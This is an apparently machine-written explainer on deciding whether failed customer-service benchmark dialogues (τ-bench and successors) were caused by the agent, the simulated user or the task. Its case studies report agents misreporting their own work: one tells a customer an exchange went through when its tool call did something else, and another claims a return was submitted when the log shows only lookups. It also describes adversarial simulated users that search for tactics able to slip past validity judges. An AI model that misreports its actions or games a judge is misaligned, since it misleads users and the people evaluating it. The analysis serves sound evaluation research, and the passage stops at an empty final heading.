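# Telling agent errors from simulated-user faults in failed dialogues

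## The parts of a simulated dialogue and the question of who caused its failure

A conversational agent is a language model that talks with a person and operates software on that person's behalf, such as to cancel an order or change a flight. Tests with real customers are slow and expensive, so developers usually test the agent with a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play the customer. Some also train agents this way. An episode is one complete conversation about one task, including its tool calls and final score. When an episode fails, the agent may have made a mistake, or the simulated user may have withheld, invented or contradicted something the agent needed. Attribution means deciding what caused the failure: the agent, the simulated user, both, or the environment (the task, the tools or the scoring program).

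### An episode in τ-bench

The usual pattern for such tests comes from *τ-bench* by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), a set of customer-service tasks from the company Sierra. It has two domains, a shop and an airline. The shop has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

The agent works from a policy document that lists the rules of the business. In the shop, for example, it must establish who the customer is before doing anything else, and it must describe any change and get an explicit yes before making it. The agent calls tools, small functions that read or write the database. The tools' code enforces some of the rules. The exchange tool, for instance, returns an error if the order has not been delivered. Other rules, such as the need for an explicit yes, exist only in the policy document, so the same tool will carry out an exchange the customer has not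 agreed to.

The simulated user works from instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, they describe Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The simulated user reads the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and it ends the episode by sending a stop signal.

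The verifier then compares the final database with a goal state that the task's writers fixed in advance, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer had to hear. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product. For Mei Davis, the only permitted change to the database is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to one particular credit card, and the agent's messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Nothing else in the conversation affects the score, so an agent that returned the bottle without asking the customer to confirm would break the policy and still score 1.

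### Why the score does not identify the culprit

The goal state is correct only if the customer behaves as instructed. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test suite for voice agents, states this assumption and adds that success can't reasonably be expected when the user fails to supply information the task requires. Suppose the simulated Mei Davis forgets her preference and asks for the exchange. An agent that does exactly what she asks will score 0, and so will an agent that hears the correct request but carries out the exchange by mistake. The final databases are identical in both cases, and the verifier checks nothing else that could distinguish them.

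The score therefore measures the agent and the simulated user together. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) paired one agent (GPT-5.5) with seven different simulated users on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. The agent's mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the user. They ran each task only once per user, so some of that difference is due to chance, but the gap on the 114 retail tasks alone was 0.298, which is much too large to be due to chance. The simulated user also broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the successful episodes, so a pass doesn't show that it behaved correctly.

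The environment can be at fault too. When Yao and colleagues read 40 failed shop episodes of the model gpt-4o, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the simulated user's private instructions and the other 36 to the agent. In those four, the simulated user could have followed its instructions exactly and still gone wrong. In *τ²-Bench*, a successor to τ-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) separate errors in the benchmark's code, in the task and by the simulated user, and they deal with the code and the tasks before they judge the user. In the later conference version of the original τ-bench paper, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) warn that a simulated user's hallucinations can make an episode fail "even if the agent is not at fault".

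### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent and the same simulated user can succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and report two numbers. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work where customers need reliability, is the probability that all k succeed. If a task has had n attempts and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

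pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The benchmark's figure is the average over tasks.

If an agent succeeds in three of five attempts at a task and k is 2, there are ten ways to pick two attempts. Three of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. Nine contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 0.9. If a simulator fault caused one of the two failures and the evaluator discards that attempt, three of the six remaining pairs contain only successes, and pass^2 rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

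The two measures differ widely in practice. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) reports that gemini-3.8-flash had a pass@4 of 0.788 and a pass^4 of 0.320 on 50 shop tasks with an ordinary simulated user. These figures exclude every conversation in which a validity judge, a model that decides whether the simulated user behaved acceptably, found the user at fault.

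### A user that profits from failure

Sharma and colleagues measured the ordinary user only as a baseline for studying adversarial users, which are simulated users that a developer optimises or trains to make the agent fail. Such users are worth testing against because language models play obliging customers, and an agent that copes with them may not cope with a difficult person. Sharma and colleagues' system, StressSim, rewrites the simulated user's planning instructions over four rounds and keeps the versions under which the agent completes fewer parts of the task. Against the resulting users, the pass^4 of gemini-3.8-flash in the shop fell from 0.320 to 0.100.

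Many of the tactics StressSim found are fair, such as holding back a detail until later in the conversation. But an adversary could give a false order number, which would lower the agent's score at least as well and take no ingenuity. A search that rewards failure, whoever caused it, does not favour the fair tactic. StressSim subtracts a penalty when the validity judge rejects the conversation, and Sharma and colleagues call separating agent failures from invalid user behaviour "a central challenge" of the method.

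Attribution errors have different consequences when the simulated user is adversarial. An ordinary simulated user makes mistakes by accident, at a rate that an evaluator can estimate and tolerate. An adversarial one searches for whatever earns reward, including faults that the judge misses, so a low rate of simulator faults in ordinary testing is little evidence that the rate will be low under an adversary.

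### Two counterfactual questions

"Who caused the failure?" is easier to handle as two questions about episodes that did not take place.

- **The faithful-user question:** would this agent have succeeded with a user that kept to its private instructions and to the conditions of a fair test?
- **The competent-agent question:** could a competent agent have succeeded with this user?

Researchers already ask both questions, though rarely together. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a τ-bench experiment in which people replace the simulated user while the agent and scoring stay the same. This comes close to asking the faithful-user question, but people also misread instructions. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators mark a user's error as critical if it can prevent even a correct agent from succeeding, which amounts to the competent-agent question.

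A competent agent here is one that succeeds by using what the policy, the tools and the user make available to it. An agent that ignored the customer and changed the right order by luck would also pass the verifier, but that would not show that the test was fair. Chance affects every episode, so both questions are about probabilities. A single rerun that succeeds might also have succeeded with the original agent and simulated user.

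The answers combine as follows.

| This agent with a faithful user | A competent agent with this user | What caused the failure |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | the user |
| fails | succeeds | the agent |
| succeeds | succeeds | the two faults in combination |
| fails | fails | either fault by itself, or the environment |

Only the top two rows clearly show who caused the failure. The third row would apply if a customer with two recent orders, against instructions, asked to cancel "my order" without saying which, and the agent picked one without asking. Either a clearer customer or a more careful agent would have prevented the failure, and no experiment can decide which of them *should* have prevented it, so assigning blame requires a convention. *HPFA* (2026), a method for tracing errors through a model's chain of reasoning, attributes the failure to the earliest step whose replacement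 could have led to success. Because the customer always speaks first in τ-bench, this rule would probably bias the verdicts against the user. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with teams of cooperating models, uses fixed principles of responsibility to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that only passed it on.

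### When either fault is enough

The bottom row is harder, as an invented episode in the shop shows. A customer has two delivered orders, numbers 41 and 14, each containing the same desk lamp and kettle. The simulated user's private instructions are to exchange the lamp and the kettle in order 41 for another colour, and to raise one item at a time unless the agent asks for the full list.

The customer asks to exchange the lamp in order 14. The agent verifies the customer's identity, reads back the order number and the new colour, gets a yes and makes the exchange. But it doesn't remind the customer to confirm that they have named every item, which the policy requires because the tool accepts only one exchange per order. When the customer then asks about the kettle, the tool returns an error. The final database has a new lamp in order 14, but the goal state has a new lamp and a new kettle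 in order 41.

Repair the customer, so that it gives number 41. The agent still skips the reminder and exchanges the lamp alone, the order closes to further exchanges, and the episode fails. Now repair the agent and leave the customer as it was. The agent asks for the full list, hears about the kettle and exchanges both items, in order 14, and the episode fails again. No lookup would have exposed the wrong number, since both orders belong to this customer and hold the same goods, and the customer said yes when the agent read the number back. (Had order 14 contained no kettle, a competent agent would have noticed the mismatch and asked. The same slip by the user would then have been survivable.)

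By the everyday test of causation, a party caused the failure only if the dialogue would have succeeded without that party's errors. In this case it would still have failed with a faithful user or with a competent agent, so by this test neither party caused the failure. Checking only one of these substitutions is more misleading, because failure with a faithful user would seem to prove the agent at fault, and failure with a competent agent would seem to prove the user at fault. An evaluator who checks both can at least see the problem, and can then rule out a broken environment by confirming that a competent agent succeeds with a faithful user, as it would here.

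The same pattern appears in other fields that analyse failures. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), which looks for the obstacles in a scene that made a vehicle or robot crash, notes that one crash can have more than one minimal sufficient explanation. When no single correction can undo a failure, *DCFA* (2026), another method for teams of models, blames the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. This rule needs a graded score. Under a pass-or-fail verifier, correcting only the order number or adding only the reminder gains nothing, so the two faults tie at zero. "Both" is the only accurate label for the lamp and the kettle. *CARE* (2026), a system that improves customer-service agents from their own failures, varies the model, its instructions and its tools independently in replays, and labels a failure "multi-cause"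 or "unknown" when it cannot isolate a cause.

How often this happens is uncertain. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) labelled 45 failed τ-bench conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They blamed both parties in one of the simulated-user conversations (2.2%) and five of the human-user ones (11.1%). These counts are too small for a reliable estimate. The label "both" can also cover failures that needed the two faults together, and an annotator who has found one glaring error may stop looking for another.

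Evaluators can answer the two questions in three ways. The first is labeling, in which a person or a model reads the transcript alongside the private instructions and judges who went wrong, estimating both counterfactuals without running either. The second is to repeat the task with a reference user, one they have reason to trust, which tests the faithful-user question directly. The third is to run other agents, called control solvers, with the same user to see whether any of them can succeed.

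## Deciding what counts as a fault of the simulated user

All three methods require first deciding how the simulated user should have behaved. Benchmark developers use three standards, and often mix them. *Obedience* means the user kept to its private instructions. *Plausibility* means a real customer might have behaved the same way. *Completability* means a competent agent could still have succeeded, given what the user said and did.

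### Where the standards disagree

Jain and Sandhu score only obedience, and describe their measure as "contract adherence, not human realism". *EVA-Bench* checked both obedience and realism. Seven reviewers rated 50 simulated airline calls on whether a real caller would plausibly have said such things and, separately, on whether the simulated caller had stayed faithful to its goal. All 50 calls passed on both counts, so the sample contains no disagreement between the two standards, though it is easy to think of cases where they would disagree.

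| What the simulated user does | Obedient | Plausible | Completable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its phone number unasked, against instructions | no | yes | yes |
| Misremembers its order number and names another of its own orders | no | yes | often not |
| Follows its instructions but talks like someone auditing the software | yes | no | yes |
| Asks to pay "with the credit card", as instructed, when the account has two | yes | yes | not reliably |

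The misremembered order number is the hardest case to classify. Real customers make this mistake, so a developer who wants realistic tests may want the simulated user to make it too. But the goal state is still based on the right number, so the mistake can make it impossible for the agent to succeed, as it did with the lamp and the kettle.

A developer can keep the realism by writing the mistake into the task. The private instructions could tell the user to give the wrong number first and to correct it when the agent reads out the contents of the order. The user would then be following instructions when it made the mistake, and the goal state would be right. Sharma and colleagues built a similar option into StressSim, whose planner decides what the user does next and can specify an error for the user to make on purpose.

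Completability matters most for attribution, because an agent shouldn't be blamed for a failure that no competent agent could have avoided. Obedience then helps identify the source of such a failure, which is the simulated user if it broke its instructions and probably the task if it followed them. Plausibility has little bearing on what caused a failure, though it affects how well the score reflects performance with real customers.

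A simulator fault is behaviour by the simulated user that breaks its private instructions or the conditions of a fair test. The fault is critical if it can make even a correct agent fail, and benign otherwise.

Benchmarks differ in which faults they act on. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) presents EHR-ChatQA, in which the simulated user asks vague questions about hospital records and the agent must clarify them and write the right database query. A validity judge reads each finished dialogue, and if the user broke any instruction, the system discards and reruns the episode, even if the agent succeeded. The judge in *EVA-Bench* looks only for deviations that would corrupt the evaluation of the agent. Across four voice agents, its checks caused 12.0% of trials to be regenerated, almost always because the user had drifted from its assigned behaviour.

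The stricter rule is easier to apply because the judge doesn't have to guess what a competent agent would have done. But it also discards episodes in which the fault made no difference. A longer dialogue gives the simulated user more chances to make a mistake, and Lee and colleagues found that their best agent succeeded less often in longer dialogues. Discarding every flawed episode could therefore remove a disproportionate number of hard ones and inflate the agent's measured success rate.

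### A list of faults

Lee and colleagues also report why their judge rejected episodes. In 41.8% of re-runs, the user had omitted a condition, such as a date range, that its question should have included. In 19.5% it had ended the conversation too early, and in 15.6% it had done something its instructions didn't mention. Another 15.4% were due to breaches of style, such as sounding like an AI assistant or revealing every goal at once, and the remaining 7.7% had miscellaneous causes.

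These are shares of the re-runs, so they don't measure how many episodes contained a fault. They also include only the faults that survived an earlier filter. A separate model checked each of the simulated user's messages before the agent saw it and had the user rewrite the bad ones, so obvious slips are probably rarer here than they would be with an unfiltered user. Correcting one kind of error also sometimes introduced another.

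Jain and Sandhu sort faults into four families. Premature disclosure is giving information before the agent asks for it. Failures of groundedness are claims with no basis in the simulated user's instructions or tool results (in some domains the simulated user can operate a device, such as a phone). Goal deviation includes stopping early and accepting an outcome that the instructions rule out. Missed information includes refusing to give a detail or skipping an action that the agent has asked for.

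The two schemes overlap heavily and can be combined into one list. The examples of the picture message, Airplane Mode and John Smith come from dialogues that Jain and Sandhu quote; the other examples are invented.

| Fault | Example | Usually |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a condition | The user wants a count of diabetic patients with no blood-sugar test on record, and never mentions the test | critical |
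| Withholds a requested detail | The agent asks for the order number, and the user, whose instructions contain it, claims not to know | critical |
| Ends too early | The user stops after the lamp exchange and never raises the kettle | critical |
| Changes the goal | The user accepts a refund although its instructions allow only an exchange | critical |
| Invents a fact | The user reports that a picture message went through, when the phone's last check had failed | critical |
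| Confirms a wrong value | The agent reads back the wrong order number, and the user says yes | critical |
| Garbles its speech (voice only) | The synthetic voice drops a letter from a booking code | critical |
| Claims an action it didn't take | The user says it is turning off Airplane Mode, and the phone stays in Airplane Mode | either |
| Discloses too early | "I'm John Smith, by the way", with a phone number, in the first message | benign |
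| Leaks knowledge | The user names the exact database entry that the agent was meant to find | benign |
| Breaks style | The user thanks the agent in the manner of an AI assistant | benign |

The best evidence for the last column comes from Jain and Sandhu, who compared the agent's pass rate in episodes with and without each family of fault, for each simulated user in each domain. Goal deviation was fairly rare, with 134 cases, and the pass rate averaged 0.515 lower in episodes that had it. Premature disclosure was the most common family, with 480 cases, but the average difference was only 0.043. In more than half of the comparisons for premature disclosure, the agent did better when the user disclosed too early.

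The figure for goal deviation probably overstates the harm the user does. An agent that has already gone wrong may lead the user to give up or accept a poor outcome. Both would count as goal deviation, although the agent failed first. In EHR-ChatQA, the instructions allow the user to leave if the agent repeatedly fails and shows no sign of progress, so the judge has to tell a permitted exit from a premature one.

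No type of fault is critical in every episode. An agent may recover from even a wrong order number if it can notice the mismatch, and the agent passed the episode in which the user left Airplane Mode on. "Benign" here means only that the fault doesn't cause failures. A user that discloses information too early or leaks knowledge does part of the work being tested, and if the episode is then scored as a success, it is a false success.

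### Hard but fair

An adversary needs a more exact rule, because it earns its reward by being difficult. Sharma and colleagues define a valid dialogue in two parts. For a user with goal g, they list the items of information I(g) that the agent must receive to complete the task. The user covers an item by stating it or by explicitly agreeing to it. The dialogue τ is valid if

C(τ) = (the user covers every item in I(g)) ∧ b_nat ∧ b_cons ∧ b_prog ∧ b_nonrep ∧ b_goal

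where ∧ means "and", and each b is a yes-or-no judgement on the user's behaviour:

- natural: the user sounds like a real customer or traveller, and not like a benchmark adversary or someone auditing an interface
- self-consistent: it doesn't contradict constraints, goals or intentions it has already stated
- progressive: it doesn't deliberately block progress once the agent has clarified matters reasonably
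- non-repetitive: it doesn't repeat the same request, correction or complaint excessively
- goal-seeking: it is still genuinely trying to get its task done

One call to a language model checks coverage, and another judges the five behaviours. A single failure makes the whole dialogue invalid. Under the judge's instructions, a user may be frustrated, cautious or confused and still pass. A simulated customer may therefore make the agent ask for every detail, but must eventually reveal all the required ones.

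This draws the line in roughly the right place, but it has some gaps. One is that an item counts as covered whenever the user mentions it, even if it is too late for the agent to act on it. If a customer first mentions the kettle after the lamp exchange has gone through, for example, they have covered both items but made the task impossible. StressSim found such tactics by itself, and 8% of its optimised prompts for τ-bench used an early action that could block or alter a later one. The tactic is fair in the shop because the policy's reminder rule protects a careful agent, but in a business without that rule it would be a critical fault that could still pass the validity test.

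Another gap is that the prompt Sharma and colleagues publish for the behaviour judge includes the dialogue but not the user's private instructions, so the judge can only tell whether the user seems to be pursuing *some* goal consistently. If the instructions are to return a kettle and keep a pet bed, a user that states every required item but also asks, politely and consistently, to return the pet bed could pass both checks while making the correct final database unreachable.

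Coverage is hard to define precisely. Under the formal definition, the user must supply an item before the agent does, but under the judge's prompt, an item also counts if the agent introduces it and the user accepts it. When two people applied the criteria to 100 dialogues, their chance-corrected agreement was lower for coverage than for any of the five behaviours.

### Two failed dialogues

Sharma and colleagues print full transcripts of failures that StressSim provoked. In one, Mei Davis, the customer from the earlier example but with a different task, reports that her office chair arrived broken. She first asks for a return, then for an exchange instead, as her instructions require. The agent, gpt-5.4-nano, lists the available replacements. She picks a black leather chair, the agent reads back the item numbers of the old and new chairs, and she says yes. The agent then tells her that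 the exchange has gone through, with $4.48 charged to her card. But its tool call had exchanged the old chair for another with the same item number.

This is plainly an agent error, since the agent submitted a change the customer hadn't agreed to and reported a different one. The customer's odd behavior did not cause the error. At one point she said "chef's knife ready", which no real customer would say to a furniture shop, and the agent rightly ignored it.

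It is less certain that the error caused the failing score. Mei Davis first asked to exchange the chair for "the same item" and gave the old chair's number. She chose the black one only after the agent said that an exchange must be for a different option. Sharma and colleagues don't print her private instructions. If she was instructed to get an identical chair, she deviated by choosing another, and the agent's mistaken call would have ordered the chair she was supposed to get. The agent would still have made an error, but something else in the episode would have to have caused the failing score.

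The other transcript comes from MultiWOZ, an older set of tasks in which a visitor to Cambridge books restaurants, trains and the like. The user books a table for six at the Lucky Star restaurant, at noon on Sunday, and the same agent model confirms it. The user's next message is "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" The user means a train, but neither this message nor anything earlier in the conversation mentions one. The agent cancels the Sunday table and books the restaurant for Monday at 17:00.

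The agent is arguably at fault, because the message is a question and doesn't ask for a change to the booking. The user had confirmed noon on Sunday one message earlier. If the agent didn't understand, it could have asked what the user meant, which would have added one message to the dialogue. It was able to ask such questions, since a few turns later it asked for the number of train passengers instead of guessing. Real people also switch topics without warning, and an agent needs to handle that.

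The case against the user starts with its question, which didn't mention a train. The restaurant table was the only thing under discussion that had a time, so a listener would naturally take the question to be about that. A person asking about a train would almost certainly have said so. The omission may result from StressSim's design, in which the module that writes the user's messages receives only the planner's notes for the current turn and has no way to detect that "train" is missing from the conversation. The user also didn't react when the agent announced the new booking, with its day and time, but went straight on to ask about departures to London. Someone who had just booked Sunday lunch would have objected, and the agent could then have tried to restore the table.

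The completability test supports blaming the agent, because a competent agent would have asked before changing anything. The user's ambiguous question is therefore a benign fault at most. But a clearer question would probably have prevented the failure too, so by the earlier table the two faults caused it together. An evaluator who has to give one label should blame the agent, since it guessed when it could easily have asked. The user's silence after the wrong booking is harder to excuse, and a developer should fix it whatever the label.

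A third transcript, from the shop, shows why a dialogue's validity and the cause of its failure need separate labels. The agent, kimi-k2.6, tells a customer that it has submitted her return, but the log contains only lookups, so the agent is clearly at fault. The customer then asks about the return label or its instructions in at least four successive messages. A strict judge could reject the dialogue as repetitive, which would remove a real agent failure from the results.

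### Faults in the task itself

Sometimes the simulated user follows its instructions and the agent does its job, but the episode fails because the task or its answer key is wrong. *SABER* (2025), a study of agents' mistaken changes to databases, reports an audit of the τ-bench tasks. The airline tasks contained contradictory booking policies. Many shop tasks left out a detail the user would need, such as which card to use when the instructions say "pay with the credit card" and the account has several. If the agent asks which card, the simulated user has to make something up. The task is at fault here, even though the transcript shows the user inventing a fact.

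Such defects are common. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline domain, part of a public leaderboard for agents, describes a cleaned set of 26 tasks and lists known problems in the other 24 of the original 50. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require something the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-cancellable flight. Some task descriptions are ambiguous, and some tasks refer to dates that have already passed, so no agent can carry out the request.

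Sierra describes its repairs to τ-bench in its announcement of *τ³-Bench*, a new version that Barres, one of the developers, dates to 18 March 2026. The repairs corrected wrong expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the scoring criteria to match the policies and software more closely. Sierra credits many of them to outside contributors, including Amazon, which carried out an audit, and Anthropic, which proposed changes. The documentation for EvalScope, a benchmarking toolkit, gives a total of more than 75 fixes and places them in the airline, retail and banking domains, whereas Sierra names airline, retail and telecom.

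A blog post by the software vendor Future AGI, a weaker source, quotes a list of the repairs that also includes adding missing fallback behaviours. A fallback tells the simulated user what to do if the agent refuses its first request. Mei Davis's preference for whichever option saved her more money was a fallback. Without it, the simulated user would have had to improvise, and the score would have depended on chance.

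Developers can prevent much of this when they write the tasks. Lee and colleagues wrote the correct database query first and derived the user's instructions from it. "How many emergency patients are there?" could mean urgent admissions or patients who came through the emergency room, and starting from the query settles which one the user means. They also reviewed by hand the tasks that agents repeatedly failed. *EVA-Bench* gives each simulated caller a decision tree that fixes its choices in advance. Attributing a failure to the agent also requires a correct answer key and a validity judge that misses nothing, so *EVA-Bench* goes too far when it cites this repeatability to describe task failures as "unambiguously attributable to agent error".

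A wrong answer key can reverse the results. When the key includes a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent that follows the policy fails, and one that ignores it passes. Evaluators could then mistake the second agent's success for proof that the task was fair and the first agent incompetent. They can avoid this by comparing the answer key with the policy and the private instructions before blaming the agent or the simulated user.

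## Labelling failed dialogues by hand

Once an evaluator has checked the answer key, the most direct way to attribute a failure is to have people read the dialogue and decide what went wrong. Studies that did this with simulated users report figures for user error ranging from 2% to 47%. Much of that spread comes from what the annotators looked for and which dialogues they read, so the figures mean little unless the reader knows the procedure used.

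### What the annotators need to see

Annotators should first remove failures that neither the agent nor the simulated user caused. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, excluded every run that failed only because of a timeout, and its annotators then looked for the agent's mistakes in the remaining runs.

For the remaining dialogues, annotators need all the information the simulated user had. When Barres and colleagues audited the simulated users of τ²-Bench, they gave annotators the general guidelines for playing a customer, the private instructions for the task, descriptions of any tools the user could operate, and the full record of messages and tool calls.

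Two of their examples show how a reader with less information could blame the wrong party. In an airline dialogue, the agent reports that an outbound flight is no longer available in economy and offers to search for others. The customer agrees and thanks it, although the customer's private instructions said to ask for a human agent in that situation. Without those instructions, the exchange looks like ordinary cooperation. In a shop dialogue, the agent asks the customer to confirm that they have listed every item they want to modify. The customer says yes and asks it to proceed, but the same message contains the stop signal, which ends the episode before the agent can act. Someone who read only the words would conclude that the agent had ignored a clear request.

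Those annotators looked only for user errors. To attribute a failure, an annotator also needs the agent's policy and a list of the differences between the final database and the goal state.

### Utterances, episodes and labels

In *τ-Knowledge*, annotators graded every utterance of the simulated user as error-free, benign or critical. Seshadri and colleagues instead gave each failed conversation a single label: agent, user, both or other.

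Grading each utterance makes the annotator check every turn and records where each fault occurred, but it doesn't show which fault caused the failure. For example, if the agent cancelled the wrong order in its third message, a critical fault in the user's tenth message didn't cause the failure. A single label for the whole episode states the cause, but leaves no record of faults for a second reader to check. It is better to mark each party's faults turn by turn and then choose one label for the episode.

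Annotators should also write down what ought to have happened. Under the guide in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they mark each agent action as correct or incorrect and, for each incorrect one, give the reason and say what the agent should have done instead. The same rule works for a simulated user. An annotator who calls a user message faulty should be able to write the message a faithful user would have sent. If the user's private instructions don't determine what that message would be, the fault is probably in the task.

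Asking annotators about only one party's errors is risky. In *PIPA*, a method for diagnosing agents that plan tasks with a user, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated traveller who asks for particular seats. The agent never acknowledges the request and leaves the seats out when it asks the traveller to confirm the booking, and the traveller doesn't object. Kim and colleagues class this as a user error, because the traveller should have followed up. An annotator whose form covered only user errors would record the traveller's silence but miss the agent's earlier, more important error.

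Early endings need a similar check, since a user may have good reason to give up. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators played the part of the user. They received the details the user had in mind but hadn't mentioned, read the conversation, and judged whether the simulated user had stopped where a person would.

### Blinding and disagreement

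Annotators who know that an episode failed may label a harmless slip as critical because they are looking for a cause. But they can't explain the failure without knowing what was wrong with the result. Labelling in two passes is a workable compromise. In the first pass, annotators mark faults and their severity without seeing the score. They can do this because a critical fault is one that *could* make a correct agent fail, whether or not it did. In the second pass, they see the score and the database differences and decide what caused the failure. They may add faults they missed, but their original labels stay on file.

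Annotators shouldn't see the names of the models either, since they may judge a model they admire too leniently. *SafeTalkCoach* (2026), a study of simulated parent-teenager conversations about health, removed the source of each dialogue and shuffled the order before labelling mistakes.

Each dialogue is usually labelled by two annotators. *τ-Knowledge* and τ²-Bench both used two, and those for *τ-Knowledge* had expertise in customer service. The two annotators for *SafeTalkCoach* started with 12 of their 120 dialogues, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28. They then wrote shared definitions and labelled another 12, and agreement rose to 0.70. After that, they divided the remaining 96 between them. The trial round is worth copying, but dividing the rest is less suitable for deciding whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault, because a failed dialogue often has two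 plausible readings and a single reader may notice only one.

When annotators disagree, they can discuss the case until they reach consensus, as the annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* did when they couldn't tell a reasoning error from an uninformative tool result. They should choose "both" only if they agree that the agent and the simulated user were both at fault, not as a compromise when each annotator blames a different party.

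### Which dialogues to label

Labelling failures is enough to find out why an agent fails, but it is also useful to label a sample of successes. If faults marked as critical are about as common in successful episodes as in failed ones, either the annotators are too severe or agents usually recover. Labelling successes can also reveal false ones. For this reason *SEATauBench* (2026), which uses a model as its annotator, divides critical user errors into those that helped the agent and those that hindered it.

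*τ-Knowledge* sampled two conversations for each of its 97 tasks, from different agent models, regardless of outcome. This gives a direct estimate of how often the simulated user makes errors. But for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, 200 random conversations would contain only about 20 failures. An evaluator who wants to estimate the simulated user's error rate both overall and among failures can sample successes and failures separately, then weight the results by how common each outcome is to get the overall rate.

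### What the studies found

In *τ-Knowledge*, 4 of the 194 conversations contained a critical user fault. Barres and colleagues found more in the older domains of τ²-Bench, where gpt-4.1 played both the agent and the user, with 13 critical errors in 100 airline conversations and 6 in 50 retail ones. They found 3 in 50 conversations in the new telecom domain, where the user operates a simulated phone whose state limits what the user can plausibly claim. (A caption in their paper gives zero for telecom, but the table and the text both give three.) With benign errors included, the rates were 47% for airline, 40% for retail and 16% for telecom.

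Kim and colleagues compared every user utterance in 50 τ-bench airline conversations with the simulated user's private instructions, and found that the user had departed from them in 11 conversations. One simulated traveller was instructed that it didn't remember its reservation number. It said so at first, but when the agent insisted, the traveller claimed to remember and made up several numbers.

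Kim and colleagues' 22% is less than half the 47% that Barres and colleagues report for the same domain, but much of the difference comes from what each study counted as an error. Nineteen of the 47 airline errors were violations of rules about how the conversation should run, such as taking turns, and a comparison with the task's instructions might not catch these. The other 28 errors per 100 conversations are close to Kim and colleagues' figure, although the two studies used different models to simulate users.

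All these samples are small, so each rate needs an interval. The textbook formula works badly for rare events, and if the annotators find no faults at all it gives an interval of zero width. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* uses the Wilson interval instead, because it remains well behaved with modest samples and with rates near zero or one. For x cases in a sample of n, with p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

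[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The table applies this formula to the published counts. It includes the results of Seshadri and colleagues, who labelled only failures.

| Source and domain | What the annotators counted | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *τ-Knowledge*, banking | conversations with a critical user fault | 4 of 194 (2.1%) | 0.8% to 5.2% |
| Barres and colleagues, telecom | critical user errors per conversation | 3 of 50 (6%) | 2% to 16% |
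| Barres and colleagues, retail | critical user errors per conversation | 6 of 50 (12%) | 6% to 24% |
| Barres and colleagues, airline | critical user errors per conversation | 13 of 100 (13%) | 8% to 21% |
| Kim and colleagues, airline | conversations in which the user broke its instructions | 11 of 50 (22%) | 13% to 35% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, retail, simulated users | failures blamed on the user | 18 of 45 (40%) | 27% to 55% |
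| Seshadri and colleagues, retail, human users | failures blamed on the user | 28 of 45 (62%) | 48% to 75% |

The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals. The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but *τ-Knowledge* used each task twice, so a flaw in a task's private instructions could affect both conversations. The rows for Barres and colleagues also assume that no conversation had two critical errors. The intervals cover only sampling error, so they would be just as narrow if the annotators had applied the wrong standard throughout.

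Narrower intervals require more labels, with about 370 labelled failures needed to estimate a share near 40% to within five percentage points. Kim and colleagues consider large-scale human review unsustainable, but they had to rely on human review because a model judge missed many of the simulated user's faults.

### Shares of episodes and shares of failures

The 2% from *τ-Knowledge* and the 40% from Seshadri and colleagues look contradictory, but the first is a share of all episodes and the second a share of failures. The two kinds of figure are related by

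user-caused failures as a share of episodes = failure rate × user's share of failures

Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks spread evenly from those their agent, GPT-4o, always failed to those it always passed. With simulated users, it failed half its attempts at these tasks, so the 40% of failures caused by the user are about 20% of episodes. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, it failed about 32% of the time. If the user caused the same share of failures there, user-caused failures would be about 13% of episodes, close to the 12% that Barres and colleagues found for critical errors in retail. The match is partly luck, because the intervals are wide, but it shows that 12% of episodes and 40% of failures can describe much the same behaviour.

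The conversion changes the figure much less for *τ-Knowledge*, because its agents failed most of their tasks. Even the best agent, when given the necessary documents, succeeded less than 40% of the time. If the 194 conversations were typical, at least 115 or so were failures, and four critical faults could account for at most about 3.5% of them.

The rest of the gap must come from other differences. *τ-Knowledge* used a newer model as the user, GPT-5.2, which its developers had found to make few critical errors. Its tasks also include rules for what the user should do at important points, such as asking for expedited shipping if the agent offers a choice. The tasks are also so hard that agents usually fail even when the user makes no mistakes. On easier tasks, the agent would cause fewer failures, so a simulated user with the same error rate would cause a larger share of the total.

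Someone correcting an agent's score needs the share of all episodes that failed because of the simulated user, while someone deciding which failures to investigate needs the share of failures that the simulated user caused. Readers can work out both if a study reports the numbers of episodes, failures and failures caused by the simulated user.

### When the user is a person

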